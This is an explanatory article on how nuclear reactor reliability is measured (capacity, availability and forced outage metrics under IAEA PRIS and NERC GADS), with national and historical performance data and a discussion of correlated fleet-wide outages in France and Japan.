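# How reliable nuclear power plants are, and how to judge reactor designs that have never been built

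## How a power reactor's reliability is measured

A nuclear power plant uses heat from splitting uranium atoms, rather than from burning coal or gas, to turn water into steam. The steam spins a turbine that drives a generator. At the end of 2024, 417 reactors with a combined capacity of 377 gigawatts (GW) were operating in 31 countries, according to *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025), the annual handbook of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Nuclear plants supplied 9% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body.

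Reactors have accumulated more than 20,000 reactor-years of experience (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and their operators have recorded how much electricity they produced. Anyone can use those records to work out how reliable reactors have been, where reliability means delivering power when people expect it. For a design that has never been built, engineers and buyers have to infer reliability from calculations, tests, prototypes, and the performance of earlier reactors. In both cases, they first need to choose which measure of reliability to use. At least half a dozen are in common use, with confusingly similar names, and their values for the same reactor in the same year can differ widely.

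### How a reactor makes electricity, and why it stops

In the reactor core, neutrons split uranium nuclei. Each split releases heat and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Operators keep this chain reaction steady with control rods, which absorb neutrons, and water carries the heat away. Most of the world's reactors are light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water and come in two main types. In a boiling water reactor, the water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine. In a pressurized water reactor, the more common type, high pressure keeps the core's water liquid, and that water heats a second circuit where the steam forms.

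A nuclear plant looks much like a coal plant from the turbine onward. It has a condenser, feedwater pumps, a generator and transformers, and it needs a river, a sea or a cooling tower to remove waste heat. A fault in any of these can stop the reactor, just as a fault in the core can.

Owners usually run reactors at full power because turning one down loses income and saves very little. The construction debt and staff cost the same at half power, and fuel is a small part of the total cost. So it is mostly gas, coal and hydroelectric plants that adjust their output as demand rises and falls. Where reactors supply most of the electricity, as in France, some of them have to adjust too.

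The most common reason a reactor stops is refuelling. Operators of a light-water reactor have to shut it down and open the vessel every year or two to replace part of the fuel, and they do as much inspection and maintenance as they can during the same weeks. Some other types, such as Canada's heavy-water reactors, refuel while running. Reactors also stop or reduce output when equipment breaks, a regulator orders a shutdown, a power line fails, demand drops and the grid operator asks for less power, or a river runs too low or too warm to cool the condenser.

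In 2024 the average reactor was completely off for 1,265 hours, about 14% of the year, according to the IAEA. Roughly four-fifths of that time was planned. Equipment failure accounted for 94% of the energy lost in unplanned full shutdowns, and human error for less than 1%. These figures are good evidence about what broke but weak evidence about why, because the agency's reporting manual, *The Power Reactor Information System (PRIS) and its Extension to Non-electrical Applications* (2005), allows only the direct cause of each outage to be recorded. If a small oil leak drips onto a hot pipe and starts a fire that shuts down the plant, the plant reports a fire. Similarly, a badly fitted valve that sticks five months later would probably be recorded as an equipment failure rather than a human error.

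### Reliability and safety

A reactor that stands idle for a year with its fuel properly cooled is safe but unreliable. Safety and reliability can also conflict in the short run. In a scram, control rods drop into the core and end the chain reaction within seconds, which protects the plant but also stops it from selling electricity. Regulators care mainly about safety. Sheehan (2016), a public affairs officer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said the agency looks at whether plants remain safe "whether or not they are operating". It leaves operating hours to the owners.

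It does track unplanned shutdowns, though, and here the two subjects overlap. The IAEA publishes a scram rate:

Scram rate = unplanned scrams × 7,000 ÷ hours with the chain reaction running

A typical reactor runs for about 7,000 hours a year, so the result is close to the number of scrams in a year. A low rate means fewer sudden disturbances to the plant, which is good for safety, and suggests that staff operate and maintain the plant well. Over longer periods, safety decisions can have the largest effect on a reliability record. Nineteen Japanese reactors that went offline after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi had not restarted by the end of 2024. People who measure nuclear reliability differ on whether to count those years against it.

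### Who keeps the records

The main international source of operating data is the IAEA's Power Reactor Information System (PRIS). The agency has collected these data since 1970 and computerized them in 1980. National liaison officers and plant operators send in each unit's monthly output, its energy losses and a coded list of outages. In PRIS, an "outage" is any period below full rated power, including a partial reduction. Plants have to report any outage that loses at least ten hours' worth of full-power output or involves an unplanned scram.

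These data are self-reported. The IAEA checks them for completeness and consistency, but whoever submits them is responsible for their accuracy. Ukraine's plants had sent no operating data for 2022, 2023 or 2024 when the IAEA compiled its 2025 handbook. Output is metered, so those figures leave little room for dispute. Classifying losses as planned, unplanned or external takes more judgement, and the plant's own staff do it.

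The North American equivalent is the Generating Availability Data System (GADS). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) runs it to collect performance data on conventional, wind and solar units and to study the reliability of their equipment (Graftaas, *Notice of Generating Availability Data System In-Person Training*). Because GADS treats a reactor like any other generator, it is the natural place to compare reactors with gas turbines. Its formulas, given in NERC's *Appendix F* (2023), follow the electrical engineering standard IEEE 762. The GADS outage rates are based on hours, while the PRIS measures are mostly based on energy.

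### The measures and their formulas

The PRIS energy measures are ratios with the same denominator, the reference energy, which is the unit's reference power multiplied by the hours in the period. Reference power is the most power the unit can supply continuously under average local conditions, after subtracting what the plant itself consumes.

The capacity factor, or load factor in PRIS, needs only a meter reading:

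Capacity factor = energy produced ÷ reference energy

Every lost megawatt-hour lowers it, whatever the reason for the loss. To separate the plant's own troubles from everyone else's, the IAEA divides losses into three groups: planned and unplanned losses, both from causes within the control of the plant's management, and external losses from causes outside it. The unit capability factor subtracts the first two:

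Unit capability factor = (reference energy − planned losses − unplanned losses) ÷ reference energy

The energy availability factor subtracts the third as well:

Energy availability factor = (reference energy − planned losses − unplanned losses − external losses) ÷ reference energy

Under the IAEA's reporting instructions, external losses lower availability. They include low or warm cooling water, floods, most strikes, fuel shortages and "coastdown", the gradual loss of power as the fuel nears the end of its cycle. Grid failures, low demand and court or government orders do not count as external losses, because the plant itself was still able to run. Operators list these events in the outage record, but the lost output lowers only the capacity factor.

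The unplanned capability loss factor isolates the losses that came as a surprise:

Unplanned capability loss factor = unplanned losses ÷ reference energy

A planned counterpart works the same way, and the unit capability factor and the two loss factors add up to 100%.

GADS approaches the matter from another side. Its forced outage rate leaves planned shutdowns out of the sum altogether:

Forced outage rate = forced outage hours ÷ (forced outage hours + service hours)

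Service hours are the hours when the unit was connected and running. The forced outage rate is therefore the time lost to breakdowns as a share of the time the unit was running or would have been running without the breakdown. A reactor running at 60% power because of a broken pump has no forced outage hours, so this rate leaves out the lost output. The equivalent forced outage rate includes it by converting each forced power reduction into hours of full outage. The conversion multiplies the reduction's duration by its size and divides by the unit's maximum capacity. A reduction of 250 megawatts (MW) lasting eight hours on a 1,000 MW unit counts as two equivalent hours.

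Equivalent forced outage rate = (forced outage hours + equivalent hours of forced power cuts) ÷ (forced outage hours + service hours)

NERC's full formula has extra terms in the denominator for pumped-storage plants and for units on reserve standby, but these are normally zero for a reactor. PRIS has a very similar measure based on energy, the forced loss rate, which divides forced energy losses by the reference energy minus the energy lost to planned outages and their overruns.

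In PRIS, plants also calculate partial losses as if the unit had been at full power when the fault occurred. In one of the manual's examples, a pump fails while the reactor is already running at reduced power at the grid operator's request. Output drops by 100 MW, but the plant records a loss of 201 MW because that is what the same failure would have caused at full power. The rule is meant to measure how serious the fault was, regardless of how much power the plant was producing at the time.

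### What makes an outage "planned"

IAEA's *Glossary of Terms in PRIS Reports* defines a loss as unplanned if it was not scheduled at least four weeks ahead, though secondary accounts differ on the notice required. For a loss to count as planned, the manual also requires that management be largely able to control and defer its start.

Under this rule, if a refuelling shutdown begins a week early, that week counts as unplanned. So does an extra week at the end if the work is unfinished. But the outage still counts as planned if its dates change at the grid dispatcher's request, or if a company in a competitive market changes them purely to sell power at a better price. In the second case, the reactor must have been fit to run at full power in the meantime.

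An unplanned outage need not be sudden. If an operator finds a leaking seal, judges that the repair can wait, and shuts the reactor down in an orderly way two weeks later, PRIS counts the outage as unplanned and includes it in the forced loss rate. GADS classifies such work separately as a maintenance outage, and NERC counts the hours as unplanned but excludes them from the forced outage rate. The same repair can therefore raise a reactor's forced loss rate in PRIS without affecting its forced outage rate in GADS.

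### A worked year

In this example, a reactor with a reference power of 1,000 MW spends 720 hours of an 8,760-hour year shut for refuelling and another 240 hours shut because of a breakdown. Smaller faults reduce its output by the equivalent of 100 hours at full power. The grid operator also requests reductions equivalent to 200 full-power hours because demand is low, and the reactor stays connected during these. It is therefore in service for 8,760 − 720 − 240 = 7,800 hours.

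| Measure | Calculation, in hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit capability factor | (8,760 − 720 − 340) ÷ 8,760 | 87.9% |
| Energy availability factor | (8,760 − 720 − 340 − 0) ÷ 8,760 | 87.9% |
| Capacity factor | (8,760 − 720 − 340 − 200) ÷ 8,760 | 85.6% |
| Unplanned capability loss factor | 340 ÷ 8,760 | 3.9% |
| Forced outage rate | 240 ÷ (240 + 7,800) | 3.0% |
| Equivalent forced outage rate | 340 ÷ (240 + 7,800) | 4.2% |

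The 340 hours are the breakdown plus the smaller faults. The PRIS forced loss rate is also 4.2% here, because its denominator is the same 8,040 hours (8,760 − 720).

The energy availability factor depends partly on why output was cut. If a warm river, rather than low demand, had caused the 200 hours of cuts, the reactor would have produced the same amount of electricity. But warm water counts as an external loss, so the energy availability factor would drop to 85.6% and match the capacity factor.

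If there was instead no breakdown but the refuelling ran 240 hours over, output is again the same, and so are the unit capability factor and the unplanned capability loss factor. The PRIS forced loss rate, though, falls from 4.2% to 100 ÷ 7,800, or 1.3%, because its formula excludes overruns from both the numerator and the denominator. In GADS, if the operator logs the overrun as an extension of the planned outage, it counts as planned hours and the forced outage rate falls to zero.

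An example year from the IAEA shows how far the unplanned capability loss factor and the forced loss rate can differ. A 985 MW unit overruns a 45-day refuelling by ten days and otherwise has only minor trouble, including a 32-hour stop after a staff error. Its unplanned capability loss factor is 3.2%, but its forced loss rate is about 0.5% because that rate excludes the refuelling overrun, which caused most of the unplanned loss. (The manual prints the forced loss rate as 5.2%, but the energy figures beside it give 0.52%, so the decimal point seems to be misplaced.)

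### How the choices behind a figure change it

The capacity factor depends on which capacity is used as the denominator, although it looks like the hardest measure to dispute. PRIS lists two capacities for each unit. Design net capacity is the figure specified in the original design, whether or not the plant ever achieved it. Reference power is the current rating, which management can amend after design changes or a new permanent licence. Published capacity factors use reference power.

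A reactor's current rating is usually close to its design capacity, but the two may differ for a new design that falls short. Suppose a reactor designed for 1,000 MW can sustain only 900 MW and runs at that level for 7,800 hours a year. Its capacity factor is 80.1% against its design capacity. If the owner re-rates it to 900 MW, the same output gives 89.0%, which hides the shortfall. Re-rating after an upgrade also lowers the capacity the output is measured against. A unit upgraded to produce 1,050 MW over the same hours has a capacity factor of 93.5% against the old rating and 89.0% against the new one. The IAEA tries to limit the effect of re-rating. For example, it counts a temporary regulatory limit on power as a partial outage, not a change in rating. Permanent changes are legitimate, and China's HTR-PM, a small gas-cooled demonstration plant, has had one. Anyone judging whether a new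 design performed as promised should therefore recalculate its capacity factor using the design capacity.

A reliable plant can have a low capacity factor if it adjusts its output to demand, which is called load following. If the grid operator in the worked year had asked for cuts worth 2,000 hours instead of 200, the capacity factor would have been 65.1%, with the unit capability factor still at 87.9%. Something similar happened at three small reactors at Bilibino, in the far north-east of Russia. For 2022–2024, the IAEA reports an energy availability factor of 85.4%, a forced loss rate of zero and a load factor of 29.9% for units of their class. Low demand is the likely explanation, since few other things lower the load factor without lowering availability. Such cases are rare. Over the same three years, the load factor for all reporting reactors was 81.7% and the availability factor was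 82.3%, so for the world fleet the choice between the two measures makes little difference.

Sheehan listed American capacity factors for 2015 as "reliability ratings": 92.2% for nuclear, 56.3% for combined-cycle gas plants and 54.6% for coal. The label is misleading because gas and coal plants spend many hours switched off when cheaper power is available, and those hours are not evidence of breakdown. Comparing forced outage rates would be fairer.

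The treatment of idle reactors probably causes the most confusion in worldwide figures. The World Nuclear Association leaves a reactor out of a year's average if it generated nothing in that calendar year, according to its *Background Information*. On this basis the average for 2024 was 83%, covering 410 of the 440 reactors the association classed as operable (*Preface to World Nuclear Performance Report 2025*, 2025). All 440 together had 398 GW of capacity, including 19 GW in suspended operation in Japan. World output in 2024 was 2,667 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 76% of the roughly 3,496 TWh that 398 GW would have produced by running without a break through the leap year.

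Leaving out the 19 GW in Japan raises the figure to about 80%. The remaining three points come from other idle units and from reactors that started or closed partway through the year, since the 398 GW is year-end capacity. The same calculation for 2025 gives about 77%, compared with the association's average of 83.7%.

The IAEA uses a different rule for which reactors to count. It does not count a reactor as operational if it is in "suspended operation", which means it has been off for an extended period, usually more than a year, and its owner intends to restart it but has set no firm date or is not pursuing the restart vigorously. Twenty-three reactors had this status at the end of 2024. A reactor that is on schedule in the middle of a two-year refurbishment still counts, and its periods of zero output are included. The World Nuclear Association would exclude it for any calendar year in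 which it produced nothing.

Both conventions are reasonable. Excluding idle reactors fairly measures how well reactors run when people are willing and allowed to run them, which is what an engineer wants to know. But someone deciding whether to build a reactor also risks having it sit idle for thirteen years after an accident somewhere else. The figure that includes idle reactors, 76%, is closer to that buyer's experience than 83%.

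The type of average also affects the result. The IAEA reports a median load factor of 86.4% for 2024, a few points above the association's mean. The two sets of reactors are not identical, but the median would tend to be higher anyway, because a few units with very bad years lower a mean much more than a median. In fleets with units of different sizes, weighting matters too. NERC's unweighted formulas count a 50 MW gas turbine as much as a 1,000 MW reactor, while its weighted formulas count the reactor twenty times as much.

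### Yearly output and power at a given hour

Two reactors with the same capacity factor can have different chances of running at a given time. Suppose one shuts down for 876 hours every spring to refuel and never fails, while another needs no refuelling but breaks down at random for 876 hours a year. Both have a capacity factor of 90%, but the first has a forced outage rate of 0% and the second has a rate of 10%. At six o'clock on a January evening, the first is certain to be running, while the second has a one-in-ten chance of being off.

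Grid planners work with outage rates because they can move planned shutdowns to mild months but have to cover forced ones with reserves. For the winter of 2024–25, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, assumed that failures would take out 16,259 MW of thermal capacity in a typical January and maintenance only 331 MW, according to Texas RE, the state's reliability monitor. For February it assumed 12,457 MW and 789 MW. Demand that winter peaked in February at 80,376 MW. ERCOT also prepared a case with extreme forced outages, because an average doesn't show how much capacity could be lost on the worst night of the year.

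Higher forced outage rates reduce the reserves that planners can count on. Utility Dive, citing NERC's 2026 review, reports that the weighted equivalent forced outage rate of North America's conventional power plants reached 9.2% in 2025, after years in which it rarely passed 8%. Coal and combined-cycle gas plants caused most of the rise.

For plants that seldom run, the ordinary rate breaks down. Take a gas turbine that runs for 200 hours a year, in 50 short spells, and is broken for 500 hours. Its forced outage rate is 500 ÷ 700, or 71%, although for most of those 500 hours nobody wanted it. NERC therefore has a demand version that counts only the broken hours in which the unit would have run. Where operators keep no record of demand, they estimate that share with a factor *f*:

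*f* = (1/*r* + 1/*T*) ÷ (1/*r* + 1/*T* + 1/*D*)

Here *r* is the average length of a forced outage, *T* is the average time the unit waits in reserve between runs, and *D* is the average length of a run. If the turbine's 500 hours of forced outage came in ten outages, *r* is 50 hours, *T* is about 161 and *D* is 4. That makes *f* about 0.095, so roughly 47 of the 500 hours count, and the rate drops to 47 ÷ 247, or 19%. A reactor that runs whenever it can spends almost no time in reserve, so *T* is close to zero, *f* is close to 1, and the demand version of the rate is nearly the same as the ordinary one.

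A planner who knows each unit's forced outage rate can calculate the chance of outages across a whole system. Suppose a system has ten 1,000 MW reactors, none of them refuelling, each with a forced outage rate of 3%. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten are running at a given moment is 0.97 to the tenth power, or 74%. The chance that exactly one is out is 23%, and the chance that two or more are out is about 3.5%. A reserve of 1,000 MW would cover the reactors' failures about 96.5% of the time.

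That calculation depends on the assumption that the reactors fail independently. Ten reactors of one design share parts, suppliers and a regulator. They may also share a river, which tends to run warm during the heatwaves that increase demand for air conditioning. When one cause disables several components or reactors at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. In the extreme case, where a shared flaw accounts for every forced outage, all ten reactors run 97% of the time and are off together for the other 3%. Each reactor's capacity factor and forced outage rate would be the same as before, but the planner would need a reserve of 10,000 MW.

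## What operating records show, by country and by decade

The World Nuclear Association puts the average capacity factor of the world's reactors, excluding idle ones, at 83.7% in 2025, up from 82.9% in 2024. World availability was 84.1%, the highest value in the IAEA's *Energy Availability Factor Trend*, which starts in 2006. The lowest was 77.4%, in 2012. The association finds that reactor performance improved most in the 1980s and 1990s, before the IAEA series begins.

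### Differences between countries

National fleets differ from one another far more than the world average changes from year to year. The percentages below come from the IAEA's *Energy Availability Factor* (2025) and *Unplanned Capability Loss Factor* (2026).

| Country | Reactors counted, 2024 | Availability 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Unplanned loss 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
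| United States | 94 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 92.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| China | 56 | 89.6 | 89.2 | 90.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Russia | 37 | 84.9 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| India | 20 | 84.1 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Japan | 14 | 59.6 | 84.7 | 82.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| United Kingdom | 9 | 77.4 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 13.1 |
| France | 56 | 53.6 | 62.2 | 71.5 | 22.5 | 15.1 | 8.0 |
| Canada | 19 | 67.7 | 69.2 | 67.8 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
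| All reporting countries | 404 | 80.6 | 82.6 | 83.8 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

The American loss of 1.4% in 2024 equals about 480 days of full shutdown, added up across 94 reactors. A few units can account for much of that. Sequoyah-2 in Tennessee shut down unexpectedly in July 2024 and was still off the following April while its owner refurbished the main generator, according to the American Nuclear Society's *U.S. nuclear capacity factors*. If the owner reported the whole outage as unplanned, this one reactor caused about a third of the national loss in 2024.

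China's 0.2% is about 18 hours per reactor a year. Plants classify their own losses as planned or unplanned, so that number deserves some caution, but Chinese reactors clearly run most of the time. World Energy's *PK of Capacity Factors of China's Nuclear Power Units in 2025* (2026) gives an average capacity factor of 93.11% for 2025 and 7,858 "utilization hours", meaning hours at full power or the equivalent. Dividing 7,858 by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 89.7%. The two percentages should match if both describe output. The higher one is probably a mislabeled unit capability factor, which would make 89.7% the figure to compare with the world's 83.7%.

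France and Canada have similar availability for different reasons. Canada's unplanned losses are modest, but its operators have been taking reactors out of service for years at a time to refurbish them, and those outages count as planned. France has had large planned and unplanned losses. In 2024 its planned and external losses came to 20.5%, against 6.1% in the United States, so even with no breakdowns the French fleet would have been available only 79.5% of the time. French reactors also adjust their output to demand. They produced 364 TWh in 2024, a capacity factor of about 68%, which is a few points below their availability.

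The United Kingdom had the highest unplanned loss of any country in 2024. It has only nine reactors, so having one off for a full year raises the fleet's loss by roughly 11 percentage points. Figures for small fleets can change a lot from year to year. Argentina's three reactors had unplanned losses of 21.8% in 2022 and 1.9% in 2023.

Japan's 82.9% covers only the 14 reactors that the IAEA considers operational. Another 19 were in suspended operation, and two of the 14 restarted only in the last weeks of 2024. Over all 33 reactors, availability was somewhere between 30% and 35%, depending on how much weight those two late restarts get. India's figure also leaves out four idle reactors, but they total only 639 MW, so including them would lower the figure much less than in Japan.

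### Two readings of the same fleet

The industry views this record favourably, and World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025* (2026) describes reliability as high across the global fleet, including among ageing units. The main critical source is the *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, an annual survey coordinated by the independent analyst Mycle Schneider. According to Green (2026), in *Nuclear power’s quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*, the survey's 2026 edition counted 411 reactors operating in July 2026, 27 fewer than at the peak in 2002, and another 30 in long-term outage, 18 of them in Japan.

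The two sides disagree mostly about which reactors to count. Thirty idle reactors are 6.8% of a fleet of 441. If they are of average size, counting them all as producing nothing lowers the association's figure from 83.7% to about 78%, close to the 77% for all operable capacity in 2025.

A reactor can be in long-term outage even if nothing broke. At the start of 2026, the critics' count of these outages included two South Korean reactors that were off because their operating licences had expired, according to WNISR's *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers*. Their owner was expected to apply to restart them.

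Green also points out that nuclear output outside China was 14% lower in 2025 than in 2006. It fell mainly because countries closed reactors or, in Japan's case, left them idle, so the decline reflects the industry's size and is poor evidence about reliability. World availability was 82.9% in 2006 and 84.1% in 2025.

### The American record since 1976

The United States has the longest detailed public record for a large fleet. Every year *Nuclear News*, the American Nuclear Society's magazine, calculates each reactor's three-year capacity factor, which is its output as a share of what it would have produced running constantly at its design electrical rating. The three-year window usually smooths out the effect of refuelling, since most American pressurized water reactors refuel every 18 months and most boiling water reactors every 24. But St. Lucie-2 in Florida refuelled once in 2002–2004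 and three times in 2005–2007, and *U.S. capacity factors* (Blake, 2008) reported that its capacity factor fell by 12 percentage points, largely for that reason.

The magazine's historical charts show only reactors that were still operating when it published them. If owners close their worst reactors, these charts overstate past performance. *U.S. capacity factors* (Blake, 2012) also gives the medians with closed reactors included.

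| Period | Median, reactors still operating in 2012 (%) | Median, all reactors at the time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–78 | 63.6 | 63.4 |
| 1979–81 | 61.9 | 60.6 |
| 1982–84 | 59.7 | 59.5 |
| 1985–87 | 64.1 | 63.6 |
| 1988–90 | 69.6 | 69.0 |
| 1991–93 | 73.2 | 72.4 |
| 1994–96 | 81.1 | 80.6 |

Leaving out the closed reactors never changes the median by more than 1.3 points. It raises the early medians, so the charts slightly understate how far the industry's typical performance has risen.

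The median reached 89.6% in 2000–2002 and has stayed close to 90% since. It was 90.96% for 2022–2024, and *Extracting efficiency* (Piercy, 2026) gives 91.29% for 2023–2025. The whole rise took less than twenty years, after a dip that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Statistical studies have tried to explain the rise.

The spread between good and bad plants matters as much as the median to someone judging an unfamiliar reactor. In 1982–1984, a quarter of American reactors had capacity factors below 47.8%, and a quarter were above 68.1%. By 2009–2011 those figures were 86.8% and 93.1%, so the gap had shrunk from 20 points to six. In 1992–1994 only two reactors exceeded 90%, according to the American Nuclear Society. In 2022–2024, 54 of 92 did, and none was below 70%.

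The surveys' use of medians can mislead, because a very long outage at a single plant barely changes a median. Browns Ferry-1 in Alabama was off from 1985 to 2007, leaving its owner without output from the reactor for 22 years. The magazine kept it in the 2005–2007 ranking with a capacity factor of 15.9%, but a figure of 60% would have given almost the same median.

Out-of-date ratings also distort the ranking. Calvert Cliffs-1 in Maryland came first in 2022–2024 with a capacity factor of 101.3%, which should be impossible over three years that include refuelling. Its owner raised the reactor's power years ago but never updated the design rating, and Blake complained in 2012 that a few owners had done this. These ratings hardly change the fleet median, but they make the top of the ranking unreliable.

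### Whether old reactors run worse

The World Nuclear Association's *Executive Summary* (2026) reports no general deterioration among reactors that have operated for more than 40 years. World Nuclear News adds that the average capacity factor rises once reactors pass 50. Both statements rest on a chart of average capacity factor by age for 2020–2025, which compares reactors of different ages rather than following the same reactors as they get older.

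A comparison of that kind can show no decline even when many reactors do decline. If eight reactors run at 90% and two have slipped to 60%, the average for all ten is 84%. If the owners close the two weaker ones, the average rises to 90%, although no reactor has improved. By 2026, 224 power reactors had closed worldwide, and none of them can lower the average for reactors in their fifties.

Long shutdowns have the same effect. Tarapur 1 and 2 in India, two of the oldest reactors in the world, date from 1969 and are in suspended operation. The World Nuclear Association still lists them as operable but leaves them out of its averages, so their shutdown doesn't lower the average for reactors of their age.

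Green reports that American reactors had a mean age of 44.7 years in mid-2026, compared with 32.9 for reactors worldwide. The United States also has some of the highest capacity factors in the world, so the older age groups contain a large share of very well-run plants.

The American lists allow a better test because they name every reactor. Of the 104 reactors in the 2009–2011 survey, 13 are missing from the 2022–2024 survey because their owners had shut them down. Those 13 had an average capacity factor of 82.6% in 2009–2011, compared with 89.2% for the other 91. The closed reactors were worse on average, as the sceptics suspected, but most of the gap comes from Crystal River-3 in Florida, which was off with damaged concrete and had a capacity factor of only 23.8%. Without it, the average for the closed reactors is 87.5%. Five of the 13 were above the fleet median, and two of them, Kewaunee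 and Vermont Yankee, were above 93%. American reactors closed because of low electricity prices and politics as well as breakdowns.

The 91 surviving reactors averaged 89.2% in 2009–2011 and 90.4% in 2022–2024, when each was 13 years older. The oldest improved more. Eight reactors had passed their original 40-year licences by the end of 2011. Oyster Creek has since closed, but the average for the other seven rose from 88.2% to 93.6% between the same two periods.

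This is fairly strong evidence that an American light-water reactor can run as well in its sixth decade as in its fourth. It is weaker evidence about what an owner should expect, since a reactor that had deteriorated badly would probably have closed and dropped out of the comparison. Britain's record suggests that the finding of "no general deterioration" may not extend to other designs, although three years of data from nine reactors can't establish a trend. All but one of those nine are gas-cooled, and most were around 40 years old in 2024. Their unplanned losses rose from 7.9% to 13.1% in two years.

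### Where the lost output went

In 1976 Charles Komanoff, an American energy analyst, broke down the output that US reactors had failed to deliver. Scheduled outages accounted for 44% of it, equipment failures for 43%, and inspections that the regulator required for 10%.

Planned losses now make up a much larger share of lost output. In 2024, reactors worldwide lost 16.2% of their potential output to planned, unplanned and external causes, and unplanned losses made up a fifth of that. In the United States, the total for 2022–2024 was 6.8%, including 0.8 percentage points of unplanned losses.

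The median American reactor of 1976–1978 fell about 37 percentage points short of full output. Applying Komanoff's split to that shortfall gives roughly 16 points for scheduled outages, 16 for equipment failures and 4 for regulatory inspections. In 2022–2024, planned and external losses together were about 6 points, and unplanned losses were less than 1. On this estimate, losses from scheduled outages have fallen by more than half, and losses from breakdowns have nearly disappeared.

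The second part of that is probably too generous. Neither the periods nor the categories match exactly. PRIS counts a repair as planned if the plant scheduled it early enough, even though Komanoff might have called it an equipment failure, so some of the apparent drop in breakdowns may come from better scheduling. The fall in the total is much harder to dismiss because it appears in metered output. By the magazine's measure, the average American reactor now falls less than 10 percentage points short of full output.

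Ordinary electrical equipment often causes long outages. Waterford-3 in Louisiana, the lowest-ranked American reactor for 2022–2024, lost 95 days of service in 2024. Its refuelling outage overran into February, a transformer fire then kept it shut down until mid-May, and in June nearby lightning probably disturbed the power supply to its protection computers. At Sequoyah, the faults were in a generator and its circuit breakers. A new reactor design with the same sort of turbines, generators and transformers will be exposed to the same faults, however good its core is.

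Refuelling overruns are the other recurring problem. Prairie Island-2 in Minnesota began a scheduled refuelling in October 2023 and did not finish until March 2024. *PSEG Power plans 200-MW nuclear uprate as company eyes data center deals* (Howland, 2026) reported a similar problem at the Salem plant in New Jersey, where a unit faced an extended outage because of degraded equipment.

### When many reactors stop together

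Unplanned losses worldwide show no clear trend. In the IAEA's *Unplanned Capability Loss Factor Trend*, they ranged from 3.2% to 5.7% between 2005 and 2024. They were 5.6% as recently as 2022, when most of the loss came from one country.

In late 2021 Électricité de France (EDF), which runs all of France's reactors, found cracks in the welds of emergency cooling pipes at its Civaux plant. It shut other reactors to look for the same fault, and by spring 2022 twelve were off for this reason. The sixteen reactors of the two newest series then in operation were the most exposed. EDF attributed the cracking mainly to the layout of the pipes, not their age.

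France had about 61 GW of nuclear capacity, so its unplanned loss of 22.5% in 2022 was roughly 120 TWh, more than two-thirds of all the unplanned losses reported worldwide. In 2023 the loss was 15.1%, or about 80 TWh. EDF was also behind on maintenance it had postponed during the pandemic, so the cracks did not cause all of the loss. If the 8.0% lost in 2024 was normal, France lost about 115 TWh more than normal over 2022 and 2023. World Nuclear Association's *Global Nuclear Industry Performance* attributes part of the 2024 rise in Western and Central Europe's output to the return of French reactors.

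Japan's shutdown was larger and much longer. Before the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the country had 54 reactors, which generated about 280 TWh in 2010. The accident wrecked four of them. The others stopped over the next 14 months, many because they did not get permission to restart after routine inspections. Japan generated no nuclear power in 2014. By the end of 2024, 14 reactors had restarted, 19 were suspended and 21 had closed for good. If the 19 suspended reactors had been as available as the Japanese reactors that ran, they could have produced about 139 TWh in 2024, or 5% of the world's nuclear output.

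The IAEA's world average for availability shows little of Japan's reactor shutdown. It fell from 81.2% in 2011 to 77.4% in 2012 but was back at 80.0% in 2014, when no Japanese reactor was running. The number of reactors in the average had meanwhile dropped from 437 to 410, because some had closed, in Japan, Germany and elsewhere, and others were idle and no longer counted.

Neither event fits the usual assumption that reactors fail independently. If each reactor in a fleet of 56 has a 5% chance of being unexpectedly off at any given moment, an average of 2.8 will be off. With independent failures, twelve or more would be off together about 1/58,000 of the time, or nine minutes a year on average, but in France the same fault kept twelve reactors off for months.

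The general relationship is easy to write down. If each of *n* equal reactors is off with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, then the share of the fleet that is off varies around its average with a standard deviation of:

√( *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *n* )

With *n* = 56, *p* = 5% and no correlation, the standard deviation is 2.9% of the fleet. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to 7.4%. Doubling the fleet to 112 reactors cuts the standard deviation from 2.9% to 2.1% if failures are independent, but only from 7.4% to 7.2% if the correlation is 0.1.

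The correlation is hard to estimate because events like these come perhaps once in a decade or two, and a fleet can run for thirty years with an apparently low correlation before someone finds the shared flaw. In Japan, most of the reactors that stopped did so because they shared a regulator that the public no longer trusted, not because of a technical fault. Building many copies of one design has advantages, such as common spare parts and staff who have solved the same problem before, and France deliberately built its fleet that way. But a buyer who orders ten copies of a new reactor before the first has run for long is also betting that the design has no serious flaw common to all of them.

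### Coal and gas plants

North America's conventional power plants had an equivalent forced outage rate of 9.2% in 2025, according to NERC, but the rate varies widely by type of plant. In recent years it has been above 10% for coal units and roughly 2% to 3% for reactors, with combined-cycle gas plants in between.

The IAEA's figures also suggest that American reactors have a lower rate of unplanned losses than conventional plants as a whole, although its definitions differ from those in GADS. The reactors' unplanned loss of 1.4% in 2024 was about 1.5% of the output they could have supplied outside planned and external outages. Even if the rate were twice as high under GADS definitions, it would still be about a third of the rate for conventional plants as a whole.

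Reactors also do well in winter, when planned outages are rare. In the first three weeks of January 2026, planned and forced nuclear outages in the United States averaged a combined 2.0 GW, about 2% of the fleet's capacity, according to the EIA's *Nuclear plants reported few outages in the first three weeks of January* (2026).

The main drawback is size. A single reactor often supplies 1,000 MW or more, and when it trips, the grid loses all of it at once. Ten 100 MW gas turbines may break down more often, but they are unlikely to all fail at once unless they share a cause, such as a frozen gas pipeline. Grid operators have to keep enough reserve to replace the largest unit that could fail, which is often a reactor on grids that have one.

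## What statistical studies say about why performance improved

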